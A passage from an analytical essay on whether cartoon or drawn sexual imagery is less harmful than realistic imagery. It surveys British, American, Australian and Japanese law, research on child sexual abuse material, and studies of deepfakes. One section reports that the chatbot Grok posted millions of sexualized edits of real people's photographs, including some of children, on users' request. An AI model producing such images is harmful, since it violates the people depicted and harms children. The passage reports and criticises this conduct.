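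### Sexual violence and British law

Images of sexual violence carry the greatest risk, because a viewer who learns the wrong lesson from them could assault somebody. British law distinguishes realistic images of sexual violence from drawings of it more sharply than film classifiers do.

Section 63 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* (2008) makes it a crime to possess an "extreme pornographic image" in England, Wales or Northern Ireland. An image must meet all of these conditions:

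- Its maker must reasonably appear to have produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
- It must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.
- It must portray one of a list of acts "in an explicit and realistic way". The list includes acts that threaten life or are likely to cause serious injury to the breasts, genitals or anus.
- A reasonable person looking at it must think that the people in it are real.

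A later amendment, *Possession of pornographic images of rape and assault by penetration*, added rape to the list. The law covers images "produced by any means", as long as the people in them look real. A photorealistic AI image of a man raping an invented woman can therefore be illegal, while an obvious cartoon of the same rape, however brutal, is not covered by this offense.

Parliament has since added to the banned subjects but kept the exemption for drawings. Since November 6, 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess or publish pornography that explicitly and realistically depicts strangulation or suffocation, according to the Ministry of Justice's guide to the new offenses, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The ban also covers penetrative sex between certain relatives, and sex in which an adult pretends to be under 16, even if the performers are only acting. Publication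 carries up to five years in prison, and possession up to two or three. These offenses, too, cover only people who appear real to a reasonable person.

*Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) already listed hanging and suffocation as examples of acts that might threaten life. The new guidance describes strangulation more broadly, as generally involving one person putting pressure on another's neck.

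The government's main reason for the new offenses is that pornography can make harmful behavior seem normal. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister, Baroness Levitt, told the House of Lords that strangulation pornography was influencing what young people thought their partners expected. She also said that the images could be acted or AI-generated, and that the penalty for possession took into account that many would not show an unlawful act taking place.

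Baroness Bertin, whose review of pornography led to the ban on strangulation images, told the Lords that 40% of young women reported being strangled during sex. She called the link between online violence and offline harm undeniable. The figure does not show how much of the behavior pornography caused, or whether realistic images had more influence than drawings. People can also easily copy the act of putting a hand on somebody's neck from a simple cartoon.

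### Should drawings be exempt?

The case for exempting drawings usually starts with the argument that they have no victim. *Pornography, Harm, and the Limits of the Law* (Malcolm, 2026) argues that coercing a performer violates somebody's rights, while the claim that fiction encourages abuse is of a different kind and needs different evidence. Malcolm writes for the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, which campaigns against restrictions on sexual fiction. Malcolm warns that if lawmakers can ban images because some viewers might do something terrible, the performers' consent is no longer enough to protect even ordinary pornography.

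This is a strong argument against punishing people for private drawings on thin evidence. But it applies equally to photorealistic AI images of invented adults, which have no performers either, so it cannot explain why British law treats the two differently. A better explanation may be that police might be unable to tell whether the victim in a photorealistic image of a rape is real, a problem they don't have with an obvious cartoon. If the law required them to prove that the victim was real, it would be hard to enforce against people with recordings of real rapes.

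Artistic freedom is another reason for the exemption, since artists may depict sexual violence to condemn or understand it. Section 63 already gives them some protection, because it applies only to images made mainly for arousal and lets a court consider an image's place in a larger story. Exempting drawings also protects cartoons whose only purpose is to make rape exciting, but it spares artists from guessing how a court would judge their motives.

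Supporters of a broader ban can reply that eroticized violence conveys its message in any style. A picture can present a woman's fear as exciting, or suggest that she secretly wants the assault, even if nobody believes the assault happened. A drawing may even do this more effectively, because the artist can leave out every bruise and give her any expression.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on how pornography influences people. If viewers treat it as information about what others enjoy, a drawing should influence them less when it seems less typical of real life. The Dutch surveys weakly support this account. But viewers might instead come to find violence exciting by repeatedly enjoying pictures of it, whatever they believe about real people. Style would then matter mainly through its effect on arousal, and Marini and colleagues did not test violent images or drawings. Neither possibility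 justifies assuming that a cartoon rape is harmless. This is a problem for developers who relax their rules for invented adults, and for Australia's classifiers if they continue to treat stylized sexual violence as having less impact.

One of Malcolm's examples illustrates that an image's message may depend little on how it looks. The British filmmaker Vex Ashley withdrew two films in which adult women play at being "Mommy", fearing prosecution under the new rules on incest pornography. The films later returned with that word dubbed out of the explicit scenes, which removed the fictional relationship but left the performers and their actions unchanged. Malcolm uses the example to show that the law punishes fantasy. It also suggests that if the relationship was what made the films harmful, a cartoon that kept the word could do the same harm and remain legal.

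## Are drawn and cartoon sexual images of children less harmful?

British law lets adults own brutal pornographic drawings of adults, but not obscene drawings of children, even invented ones. Japan permits such drawings of children, and an American appeals court has held that people may keep obscene images of invented children at home. All three countries ban sexual photographs of real children. They treat drawings differently partly because they disagree about whether a picture can do harm when no child was involved in making it.

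Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children. Producing a photograph of abuse involves abusing a child, and circulating it prolongs the victim's suffering. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven kinds of known or possible harm from AI-generated CSAM: depicting real children; coercion, grooming and extortion; normalization of abuse; a gateway to offending; exploitation of children by their peers; obstruction of police work; and commercial incentives to produce more. They mostly discuss increasingly realistic images. Whether each harm also applies to a cartoon depends largely on whether the cartoon is based on a real child.

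### Cartoons of real children

Offenders use AI to make new sexual images of known abuse victims, and of children whose ordinary photographs they find on social media. The children may feel humiliated, ashamed or violated. A cartoon can cause the same feelings if somebody recognizes the child. A survivor might also recognize her own abuse in a cartoon made from a photograph of it, even if nobody else could tell it was her.

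Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey by Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, in which 84% of teenagers and young adults said that deepfake nudes harm the people they depict. Deepfakes are meant to look real, so the survey does not show how much a cartoon would harm the person it depicts.

Minors can also use cartoon images to exploit their peers. In another Thorn survey, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. A classmate would be no harder to recognize in a cartoon than in a realistic image. Teenagers might also find the cartoon easier to pass off as a joke, which could make them more willing to make and share it.

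Extortion is different because it depends partly on a picture being believable. An offender may threaten to send a fake nude to a child's friends and family unless the child pays or supplies real sexual images. Among reports of financial extortion in which researchers could identify the tactics, 11% involved fabricated images. A child may be terrified that people will think the picture is genuine, and an obvious cartoon should reduce that fear. It would not remove the embarrassment, so some threats would still work.

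Stylization can spare viewers some distress, but it could delay the rescue of a child who is still being abused. Investigators search photographs for details that might reveal who and where the child is, and AI editing can erase them. Converting a photograph to a cartoon would probably erase more, and police might then mistake a record of real abuse for fantasy. It might also defeat hash matching. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, an appeals court ruling on AI-generated images, Lee (2026) cites a warning that offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse by making them look computer-generated.

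### Cartoons of invented children

If the child is invented, there is no victim for anyone to recognize or blackmail, and an obvious cartoon should not send police looking for a child. The remaining harms come through the people who see the picture or pay for it.

The way the generator was built may also cause harm. Researchers found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images, and developers trained earlier versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on data that included some illegal material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues regard this as a further violation of the children in those photographs. If they are right, a cartoon from such a model has a connection to real victims that a pencil drawing lacks. But any such harm comes from the choice of training data and is the same whether the user asks for a cartoon or a photograph.

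Offenders can use sexual images to groom children even if the images show no real child. In 1996 the United States Congress declared that computer-generated images carry the same grooming risk as photographs, but this was a judgment that nobody could ethically test on children. Cartoons might persuade children less than photographs do, but they might also make children less wary, since children associate cartoons with entertainment.

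The normalization argument starts from research suggesting that people who view CSAM tend to play down the harm rather than openly endorse abuse. A cartoon makes this easier, because the viewer can truthfully say that no child posed for it. The viewer might then play down the harm of photographs too. Public confusion about the law could contribute to normalization. In a British survey, 40% of adults thought AI-generated CSAM was legal or were unsure.

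Ó Ciardha and colleagues also worry that AI can produce more extreme scenes than existing photographs show. Artists have always been able to draw such scenes, but AI is faster and lets someone who cannot draw get a picture that matches a private fantasy. If extreme content itself pushes people towards abuse, hand-drawn pornography should already have had some of this effect.

The gateway argument describes two routes to offending. Some people may become bored with legal adult pornography and look for something more extreme. Others have long had a sexual interest in children but hold back because of their morals or fear of arrest. Synthetic images may seem like a safe outlet to them but gradually weaken their restraint. Cartoons could be more tempting because they seem more innocent than photorealistic images and are legal in some places. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization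 that finds CSAM online, reported in 2024 that some forum users discussed sharing AI images with non-offenders as a deliberate gateway to real abuse images. These discussions show what the users hoped would happen, but they don't establish how often it does.

Finally, people can sell cartoons as they sell other images. The IWF has found offenders taking custom orders, and its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes subscription sites where customers generate sexual content from a choice of child models, some clearly based on known victims. A trade in drawings of invented children would fund more drawings, but it would harm real children only if it also increased demand for images of them, for example by attracting customers who later wanted photographs.

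### Does viewing such material lead to abuse?

Researchers can't run randomized experiments to test whether viewing sexual images of children leads people to abuse a child, so they survey users, study convicted offenders, or compare national crime rates. Most of this work concerns photographs of real abuse or pornography in general, so applying it to cartoons requires a further guess.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 study to support the idea of escalation. In it, Tegan Insoll and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 people who were looking for CSAM on the dark web. Those who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children. Many respondents feared that their viewing would lead them to commit sexual acts.

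The survey reached people whom the police had not caught, which is a strength. But the respondents volunteered, and nobody could check their answers. The survey also could not separate the effect of viewing the material from the effect of whatever drew people to it.

An invented example shows how misleading the resulting figures can be. Suppose 100 people have a strong urge to abuse children and 30% of them will do it, while 900 people have a weak urge and 1% of them will. Suppose also that 80% of the first group and 10% of the second look at sexual images of children, and that looking has no effect on anybody. About 15% of the viewers will commit abuse, compared with less than 2% of the others. If looking actually halved each viewer's risk, about 7% of viewers would still commit abuse, so someone comparing the two rates in a survey could wrongly conclude that looking increases the risk.

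Records of convicted offenders have the same weakness. Lee cites a 2021 United States Sentencing Commission study, which found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in other "aggravating conduct" before or during that offense. Possession cannot have caused conduct that came before it, and people who get caught may differ from those who don't.

The Commission reported in 2012 that most research did not suggest that viewing CSAM causes sex offenses in the absence of other risk factors. Among offenders already judged low-risk, how often they used pornography did not seem to predict reoffending. The footnote also quotes a 2009 psychology article with three explanations for the link between deviant fantasies and deviant behavior: the fantasies may encourage the behavior, people may be reliving what they have already done, or another factor, such as a high sex drive, may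 cause both. Lee calls the literature inconclusive.

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from the Czech Republic. Milton Diamond and colleagues compared crime records from before and after pornography became legal there, following the end of communist rule in 1989. Possessing child pornography was also legal for many years afterwards. Reported child sexual abuse fell, as we would expect if some potential abusers were using pornography as a substitute.

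However, much else about the country changed at the same time, including its police, its economy and perhaps people's willingness to report abuse. National totals also cannot show whether the people who looked at pornography were the ones who might otherwise have abused children. And the material included photographs of real children, so even if later abuse did fall, the fall would have depended on images whose production required abuse.

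None of these studies separates people who look only at drawings from everyone else. A useful study would follow such people for years, alongside similar people who use no sexual images of children. It would measure both groups' sexual interests and past offenses at the start. Recruiting people who use the drawings would be hard in Britain or Australia, where they would be admitting to a crime.

### Normalization or substitution?

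In *Submission on Modernising Australia's Classification Scheme*, Malcolm (2024) extends the argument that drawings have no victim to what Malcolm calls fantasy and fictional sexual materials, which include art, fiction and fetish content. Malcolm supports the ban on sexual photographs and videos of real children, who cannot consent to them, but would decriminalize possessing or importing fictional material for noncommercial use and punish people only for exposing children or unwilling adults to it.

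Obscenity law in Australia grew out of a Victorian-era test of whether a work tended to "deprave and corrupt" its audience. Malcolm says that courts never investigated this as a question of fact, but presumed that any work they found indecent corrupted people, and that no evidence could overturn the presumption. Malcolm wants a panel of advisers to commission research into the possible harms and benefits of fictional material, including its effect on rates of abuse. The proposal is sensible, but it implies that nobody has yet shown the benefits.

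In 2018, before modern image generators existed, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri suggested that material made without any real child may not be harmful in itself, and that it might prevent some abuse by giving people another outlet.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that the usual comparison between providing AI images and supplying drugs to addicts fails. A clinic can measure a dose and supervise the patient, while people use AI images alone, in unlimited quantities, and often in online communities that encourage them. The images might therefore strengthen a sexual interest in children instead of satisfying it. The researchers also point to the use of real children's likenesses and the training of models on abuse photographs, and conclude that claiming the images are harmless requires "extraordinary evidence".

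That conclusion is fair for the AI images they mainly discuss, many of which involve real children. It is less convincing for a hand-drawn picture of an invented child, because only the arguments about viewers and buyers apply to it. They acknowledge that there is little evidence of a direct link between harm-minimizing beliefs and offending, which is important to the normalization argument. They also leave open the possibility that carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, could help some people avoid offending, though only with strict ethical and legal limits.

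People on both sides have commitments that might affect how they read weak evidence. Malcolm is a campaigner. Portnoff, one of Ó Ciardha's coauthors, works for Thorn, and another, Buckley, used to be head of child safety at Google. There is no good evidence that drawings of invented children either prevent or cause abuse. Drawings of a recognizable child harm that child whichever side is right.

### The American line between real and invented children

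In 1982 the United States Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children whether or not the images are obscene. Its main reason was that making them involves abusing a child. In 1990 it also allowed states to ban keeping such images at home.

Congress then banned computer-generated images that merely appeared to show children. The Supreme Court struck that ban down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because no child took part in making such images and the ban did not require them to be obscene. The challenge did not cover a separate ban on altering innocent pictures of real children, and the Court remarked that such images do affect real children's interests. Lee summarizes the government's four main arguments for the broader ban and the Court's replies. They carry different weight for an obvious cartoon of an invented child:

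| Government's argument | Supreme Court's reply | Does the argument fit an obvious cartoon? |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers may use the images to groom children | The government cannot ban speech fit for adults because children might see it | Yes, if the child understands the drawing |
| The images encourage people to commit abuse | The government had shown only a remote connection | Possibly, but direct evidence is lacking |
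| The images sustain the market for real abuse material | If invented images were equally good, few people would risk making real ones | Weakly, because a cartoon is a poorer substitute |
| Prosecutors may be unable to prove that a real image is real | The government cannot suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech | No, unless someone has redrawn a real photograph |

Congress tried again in 2003 with a law limited to obscene images. Under American law, a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The 2003 law covers "a visual depiction of any kind", explicitly including drawings and cartoons, and the child need not exist. A cartoon style therefore doesn't exempt an image from the law, though serious artistic value could.

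Eddie Seaton challenged this law after a jury convicted him of receiving obscene anime images, among other charges. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a federal appeals court ruled against him because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children depicted are real or fictional. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in March 2026. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) stresses that the image was a hand-drawn cartoon with no real or real-looking person in it.

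Steven Anderegg's case concerns photorealistic images. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion to generate hundreds of sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that the images in the charges do not show any actual child. He faces charges of producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and of transferring them to a minor.

On August 25, 2026, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their homes. The other three charges remain. The ruling is compatible with Seaton's conviction for receiving images, because the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to obtain it from someone else.

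The judges were uneasy about the result. Lee wrote that the government had made the same arguments the Supreme Court rejected in 2002, and that a lower court could not overrule that decision despite advances in technology. In a separate opinion, Lee and one of the other two judges asked the Supreme Court for further guidance. Calvert (2026) repeated the call in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

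If the Supreme Court revisits the subject, the best new argument for a stricter rule will be that police can no longer tell invented children from real ones. That argument could justify treating photorealistic images more severely than obvious cartoons, a distinction the obscenity law does not currently make.

### Britain, Australia and Japan

Britain treats photographic and non-photographic images differently, but bans both. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the law treats AI images that are indistinguishable from photographs as photographs. Cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic images fall under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. As under the law on extreme pornography, an image must be pornographic and obscene to be illegal under section 62, and it must also have certain sexual content.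 Possession carries up to three years in prison, compared with up to five for an indecent photograph of a child.

When the Home Office proposed the offense in 2007, it acknowledged knowing of no research linking such images to offenses against children. It relied on the view of police and child welfare groups that the images could legitimize and reinforce inappropriate attitudes to children, which is the normalization argument. The lower maximum sentence is consistent with the harm being less certain.

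Australia's best-known case, *McEwen v. Simmons* (2008), concerned sexual cartoons of the child characters from *The Simpsons*. The defendant argued that the characters were not people, but Justice Michael Adams of the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that a "person" in the relevant laws could be fictional and need not look realistic. Adams accepted that the laws were mainly meant to prevent the exploitation of real children, but reasoned that they also aimed to deter other material, including cartoons, that could increase demand for images of real abuse.

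The demand argument seems weak for characters who look so little like real children, because somebody who enjoys parodies of a television family may have no interest in photographs of abuse. Another viewer might collect both, but the court did not need evidence of how many people do, because it was deciding what the law meant, not whether it was wise.

Japan banned the possession of child pornography for sexual gratification in 2014 but left out manga, animation and computer graphics that do not depict real children. The law exists to protect the rights of actual children, and publishers and artists had warned that a broader ban would restrict freedom of expression. An earlier version of the bill would have had the government study whether such material was connected with abuse, but lawmakers dropped that provision. Japan's general obscenity law still restricts what people can distribute.

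Some artificial images are illegal even in Japan. In 2020 its Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from photographs of a real girl. Japanese law therefore depends more on whether an image was made from pictures of a real child than on the technique used to make it, as does the American ban on altered pictures.

These differences make international enforcement difficult. IWF notes that AI-generated sexual images of children are still legal in some EU member states, though a proposed directive would criminalize making and distributing them.

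### How much of this material is there?

The IWF counts non-photographic images separately because of how British law is written. *Our Dynamic Lists* reports that in 2025 IWF analysts found 439 web addresses with illegal non-photographic images of children, down slightly from 460 in 2024. They found 8,988 prohibited images and videos, a category that includes computer-generated pictures, manga and drawings.

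In 2025, Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts assessed 4,586 AI-generated images as realistic child sexual abuse and only 81 as prohibited non-photographic images. The realistic ones made up about 1% of the 449,298 images that the IWF recorded as showing child sexual abuse that year. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports a total of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024.

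Offenders may make AI cartoons often even though the IWF has counted few. The IWF counts only what it finds and what people report, and people may be less likely to report a cartoon than an image that looks like a photograph. People can also create images on their own computers and never post them.

Severity figures partly support the concern that AI encourages more extreme content. British analysts sort criminal images of children into three categories, with A the most severe and C the least. Category A made up 23% of realistic AI images in 2025, compared with 15% of other images. But category C was also more common, at 64% compared with 50%. These figures measure what people generated, so they cannot show whether anyone's tastes became more extreme over time.

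The IWF assessed 6,310 AI images as meeting the legal definition of CSAM in the first half of 2026, according to the bdnews24 report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That was 40% more than in all of 2025, for which Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives a total of 4,512. The IWF's own annual data put the 2025 total at 4,586, which would make the increase 38%.

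Reports from children themselves are rising too. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes figures from Report Remove, a service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports involving images that children believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Every report came from a real child who feared being recognized, though not all of the images were necessarily made with AI.

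National bans on drawings have limited reach. Of the 439 web addresses with non-photographic images that the IWF identified in 2025, only one was on a server in Britain, where the IWF could ask the host to remove the content. For the rest, it could only offer the addresses to companies that wanted to block them.

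## Does style matter when the sexual image shows a real person without consent?

Nonconsensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person, adult or child, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Many recent examples are deepfakes, which are lifelike AI-generated images or videos of real people, but the definition also covers drawings. People disagree about how much a cartoon style would reduce the harm to the person shown.

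### Deception or lack of consent?

One view is that a sexual deepfake is wrong because it makes people believe something false. A manager may think an employee appeared in pornography, or a husband may think his wife had an affair. Nobody would take an obvious cartoon as evidence of either, so on this view stylization removes most of the wrong.

Another view is that the wrong lies in using someone's likeness sexually without consent. A cartoon does this as much as a photograph if people can tell who it shows. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) defends this view and says philosophers increasingly share it. Mahr argues that people who make sexual deepfakes often want to humiliate a woman and show their power over her, and that fooling viewers is not the main aim.

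Mahr's best example is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who was the subject of a fake pornographic video that spread online in 2018. Few people believed it, according to Mahr, but it drew a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Ayyub could tell the body was someone else's, but still ended up in hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety, and became much more cautious about posting online.

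Ayyub's case shows that a fake can do serious damage even when few people believe it. It does not show that a cartoon would have done the same, because the video still looked real. Mahr's historical examples are closer to stylization. People used paintings to shame others in the Middle Ages and crudely edited photographs in the 2010s. Mahr concludes that realism is "secondary", but also writes that deepfakes amplify this kind of abuse by making the fake seamless. If so, a cartoon might be less harmful than a deepfake but still harmful.

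The legal scholar Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to privacy. Keren-Paz compares private information to a gene, and depictions of it to alleles, the different forms a gene can take. On this view, if somebody's naked body is private, so is every depiction of it, accurate or not. Publishing a fake nude therefore invades the person's privacy, just as publishing a real one does.

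Keren-Paz extends this argument to "known fakes", which a reasonable viewer would recognize as fake because they are drawn, badly made or labeled. This step is harder to defend, because an obvious cartoon shows only what the artist imagined, while a lifelike fake seems to reveal what the person looks like undressed. Keren-Paz admits uncertainty here, but replies that a false association can persist even when people know it is false. In psychological experiments, reading that "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as reading that she did. A cartoon might do similar damage, although those experiments used sentences, not pictures.

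Mahr draws on two philosophical arguments. Carl Öhman asked in 2020 why many people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of somebody and never show it to anyone, when most people accept private sexual fantasies and the two seem much the same. He argued that we cannot judge deepfakes one at a time, because as a practice they contribute to inequality between men and women. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argued in 2023 that distributing a sexual deepfake tampers with someone's social identity. They find deepfakes especially worrying because their vividness makes them hard to doubt. A cartoon is easier to doubt, so on their account style could make the wrong less serious without removing it.

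A sexual deepfake can both deceive viewers and use someone's likeness without consent. An obvious cartoon of the person avoids only the deception. How much this helps depends on how much of the harm comes from the deception, which surveys can partly show.

### What people think of labeled fakes

*Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos made without the consent of the person shown. Some of the videos were labeled as fictional. The label made nonsexual deepfakes seem substantially less wrong but made no such difference to pornographic ones. Respondents also saw nonsexual deepfakes as less wrong if they did not show something shameful, such as illegal drug use.

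We would expect this if people object to nonsexual deepfakes mainly because they deceive, and to sexual ones mainly because they use someone without consent. Consistent with this, participants in a follow-up study by Kugler and Pace thought that making and sharing deepfake pornography was as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

But findings about "fictional" labels may not apply to cartoons, because a labeled deepfake, unlike a cartoon, still shows what looks like a real person's naked body. If labels fail because the person shown did not consent, a cartoon should fail too. If they fail because viewers react to what they see and ignore what they read, a cartoon might do better. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also measured what the public thinks is wrong, not how much the person in the image suffers.

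Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, came closer to the victim's point of view by asking people to imagine themselves in a video. They gave 315 American adults short descriptions of a synthetic video that somebody had made of them without their knowledge. The descriptions varied in three ways:

- The maker was a stranger or an intimate partner.
- The video showed the respondent performing a sexual act, saying something or playing a sport.
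- The purpose was to harm the respondent, to entertain or to give the maker sexual pleasure.

The sexual video that people objected to least was one a partner made for sexual pleasure, and 82% of those who considered it still found it unacceptable. By comparison, 45% objected to a partner making a video for entertainment that showed them saying something, and 32% objected to a video that showed them playing a sport.

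Their reasons differed too. One respondent feared that words in a fake video could be "used against me", because AI can seem realistic. This objection is about deception, so using a cartoon would largely address it. Some objections to the sexual videos were about ownership of the body. "My body and how it looks belongs to me", one respondent wrote. But another worried that a sexual video would tarnish their image in society, so deception seems to matter for sexual images as well.

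The sport videos are a useful test because their content was innocent. Changing a stranger's purpose from entertainment to sexual pleasure cut the odds of a more favorable rating by roughly four fifths, according to a calculation from the statistical model that Brigham and colleagues report. This estimate is imprecise. The video's content was the same for both purposes and no more deceptive, so respondents seem to have objected to the sexual purpose.

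Asked about a stranger making a sexual AI video for pleasure, one respondent disliked the idea but compared it to "drawing a picture" of a fantasy, which they said they could not stop people from doing. Keren-Paz similarly argues that the law should let people make a sexual fake for their own use but hold them liable if it gets out, even by accident. Both comments concern private images, so neither suggests that sharing a drawing is harmless. Respondents were more opposed to sharing the videos than to making them.

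In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia a nude image that they knew was AI-generated. Nobody in the images was real, but the researchers asked participants to imagine that somebody had used an app to undress a person in a photograph from social media and then posted the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the harm of sharing the image at 4.22 when it showed a woman and 4.07 when it showed a man. They rated the harm of creating it almost as high, at 4.17 and 4.04. Men rated the harm lower than women did, whether the image showed a woman or a man.

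Participants therefore saw serious harm in images they knew to be fake. The images did not look perfectly real either, as other people had rated their average realism between 2.99 and 3.72 out of 5 in advance. This suggests that people can think an image harmful even when it does not look completely real. But all the images were meant to look like photographs, and participants had to imagine that they were made from a photograph. Eaton and colleagues checked that differences in realism did not explain their findings about gender and country, but did not report whether people who found an image less realistic also thought it less harmful.

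None of these three studies varied style, but researchers could do so fairly easily. They could describe an image to different groups as a lifelike fake of a real person, a labeled lifelike fake of that person, an obvious cartoon of that person, or a cartoon of nobody in particular. Similar ratings for the first three and a much lower rating for the last would be strong evidence that the public cares about whom an image shows and not how it looks. Even then, only people who have been shown in such images could say how much the style mattered to them.

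### Grok's "undressed" photographs

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Users could reply to somebody's photograph with an instruction, and Grok's account on X would post the altered version publicly.

On December 29, Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click. Two days later, he posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days after Musk's post, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before it.

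The most widely quoted figures come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The center randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days and used an AI model to judge whether each was photorealistic and sexualized, and how old the people in it were. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, which gives an estimate of 3,002,712 across the platform. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which researchers checked by hand, giving an estimated total of 23,338.

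The definition was broad. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that it included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, in a sexual position, or with sexual fluids. Many of the images would have been unremarkable if the people in them had chosen to pose that way. The center also did not examine users' prompts, so it could not tell edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones.

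Other evidence suggests that many of the people were real and had not asked for the images. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that 95% of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. Only about a quarter of the posts, or somewhat more, asked for images, so the figures for image requests could differ. In a separate sample of 20,000 images, Bouchaud found recognizable public figures in just 6%, which suggests that most people in the images were ordinary users or minor influencers.

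Conger and colleagues made a more conservative estimate that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 images and checked some of the results by hand. The center's estimate of 3 million is higher partly because it also included sexualized images of men and children and covered two more days.

Cartoons hardly appear in these figures because the center's definition of "sexualized" required photorealism. A sexual cartoon of a real woman would not have counted, so the 3 million figure can't show how often people asked Grok for sexual drawings of someone they knew.

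The center did count cartoons of children separately. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) gives an estimate of about 9,900, mostly in the style of Japanese animation. Each sampled image stood for about 231 on the platform, so the estimate must rest on about 43 images, and the true number could be anywhere from roughly 7,000 to 13,000. If all of them were sexualized, as the context suggests, cartoons made up about 30% of Grok's sexualized images of children. They made up less than 2% of the AI images that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed as illegal in 2025. The two groups used very different thresholds, and swimwear alone would rarely make an image illegal. Even so, the gap supports the suspicion that the foundation misses many cartoons.

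X responded slowly. On about January 8, it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On January 14, after Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations, it said it would stop the account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website could still make sexual images in private. In November 2026, two state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

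### "No more real than a Tom & Jerry cartoon"

Grok's images showed real women, but some X users defended them as fictional. Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, quotes one description of them as "no more real than a Tom & Jerry cartoon". The comparison fails because the women in the photographs exist, unlike Tom and Jerry. Grok's images also looked like photographs, so even if cartoons were harmless, that would not excuse them.

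Fisher, a philosopher, replies that people can have strong feelings that contradict what they know. Someone looking down from a tall building may be terrified despite knowing they are safe. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament who found undressed images of herself, told the BBC that she knew they were AI-generated, but that "viscerally inside it's very, very realistic". Fisher argues that this realism makes victims feel humiliated and violated, as if someone had shared a real intimate photograph.

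This reply is a better argument for stylization than the one the images' defenders offered. If part of Asato's distress came from seeing what looked like her own body, a crude cartoon should have distressed her less. She already knew the pictures were fake, so the cartoon would only need to look less like her to have this effect, without changing anybody's beliefs.

Fisher's other explanation applies to cartoons too. Victims are also horrified that somebody felt entitled to strip them, and a person who asks for a cartoon of a woman being stripped has shown the same attitude. Some of Grok's images seem to have had little purpose except to degrade people. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. Nobody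 would have believed that either woman posed for these pictures, and turning the pictures into cartoons would hardly have made them less cruel.

Fisher also compares the images with assaults on avatars, the figures that represent users in virtual reality. Women report serious distress after other users grope or surround their avatars. Fisher attributes this partly to realism, but many avatars look like cartoons, so people may feel violated through a cartoon if they strongly identify with it. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a picture, an avatar moves with its user. Still, it suggests that a cartoon with someone's face, hair and clothes could feel like an attack on that person, especially now that style tools are designed to keep people recognizable.

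### Would the law reach a cartoon?

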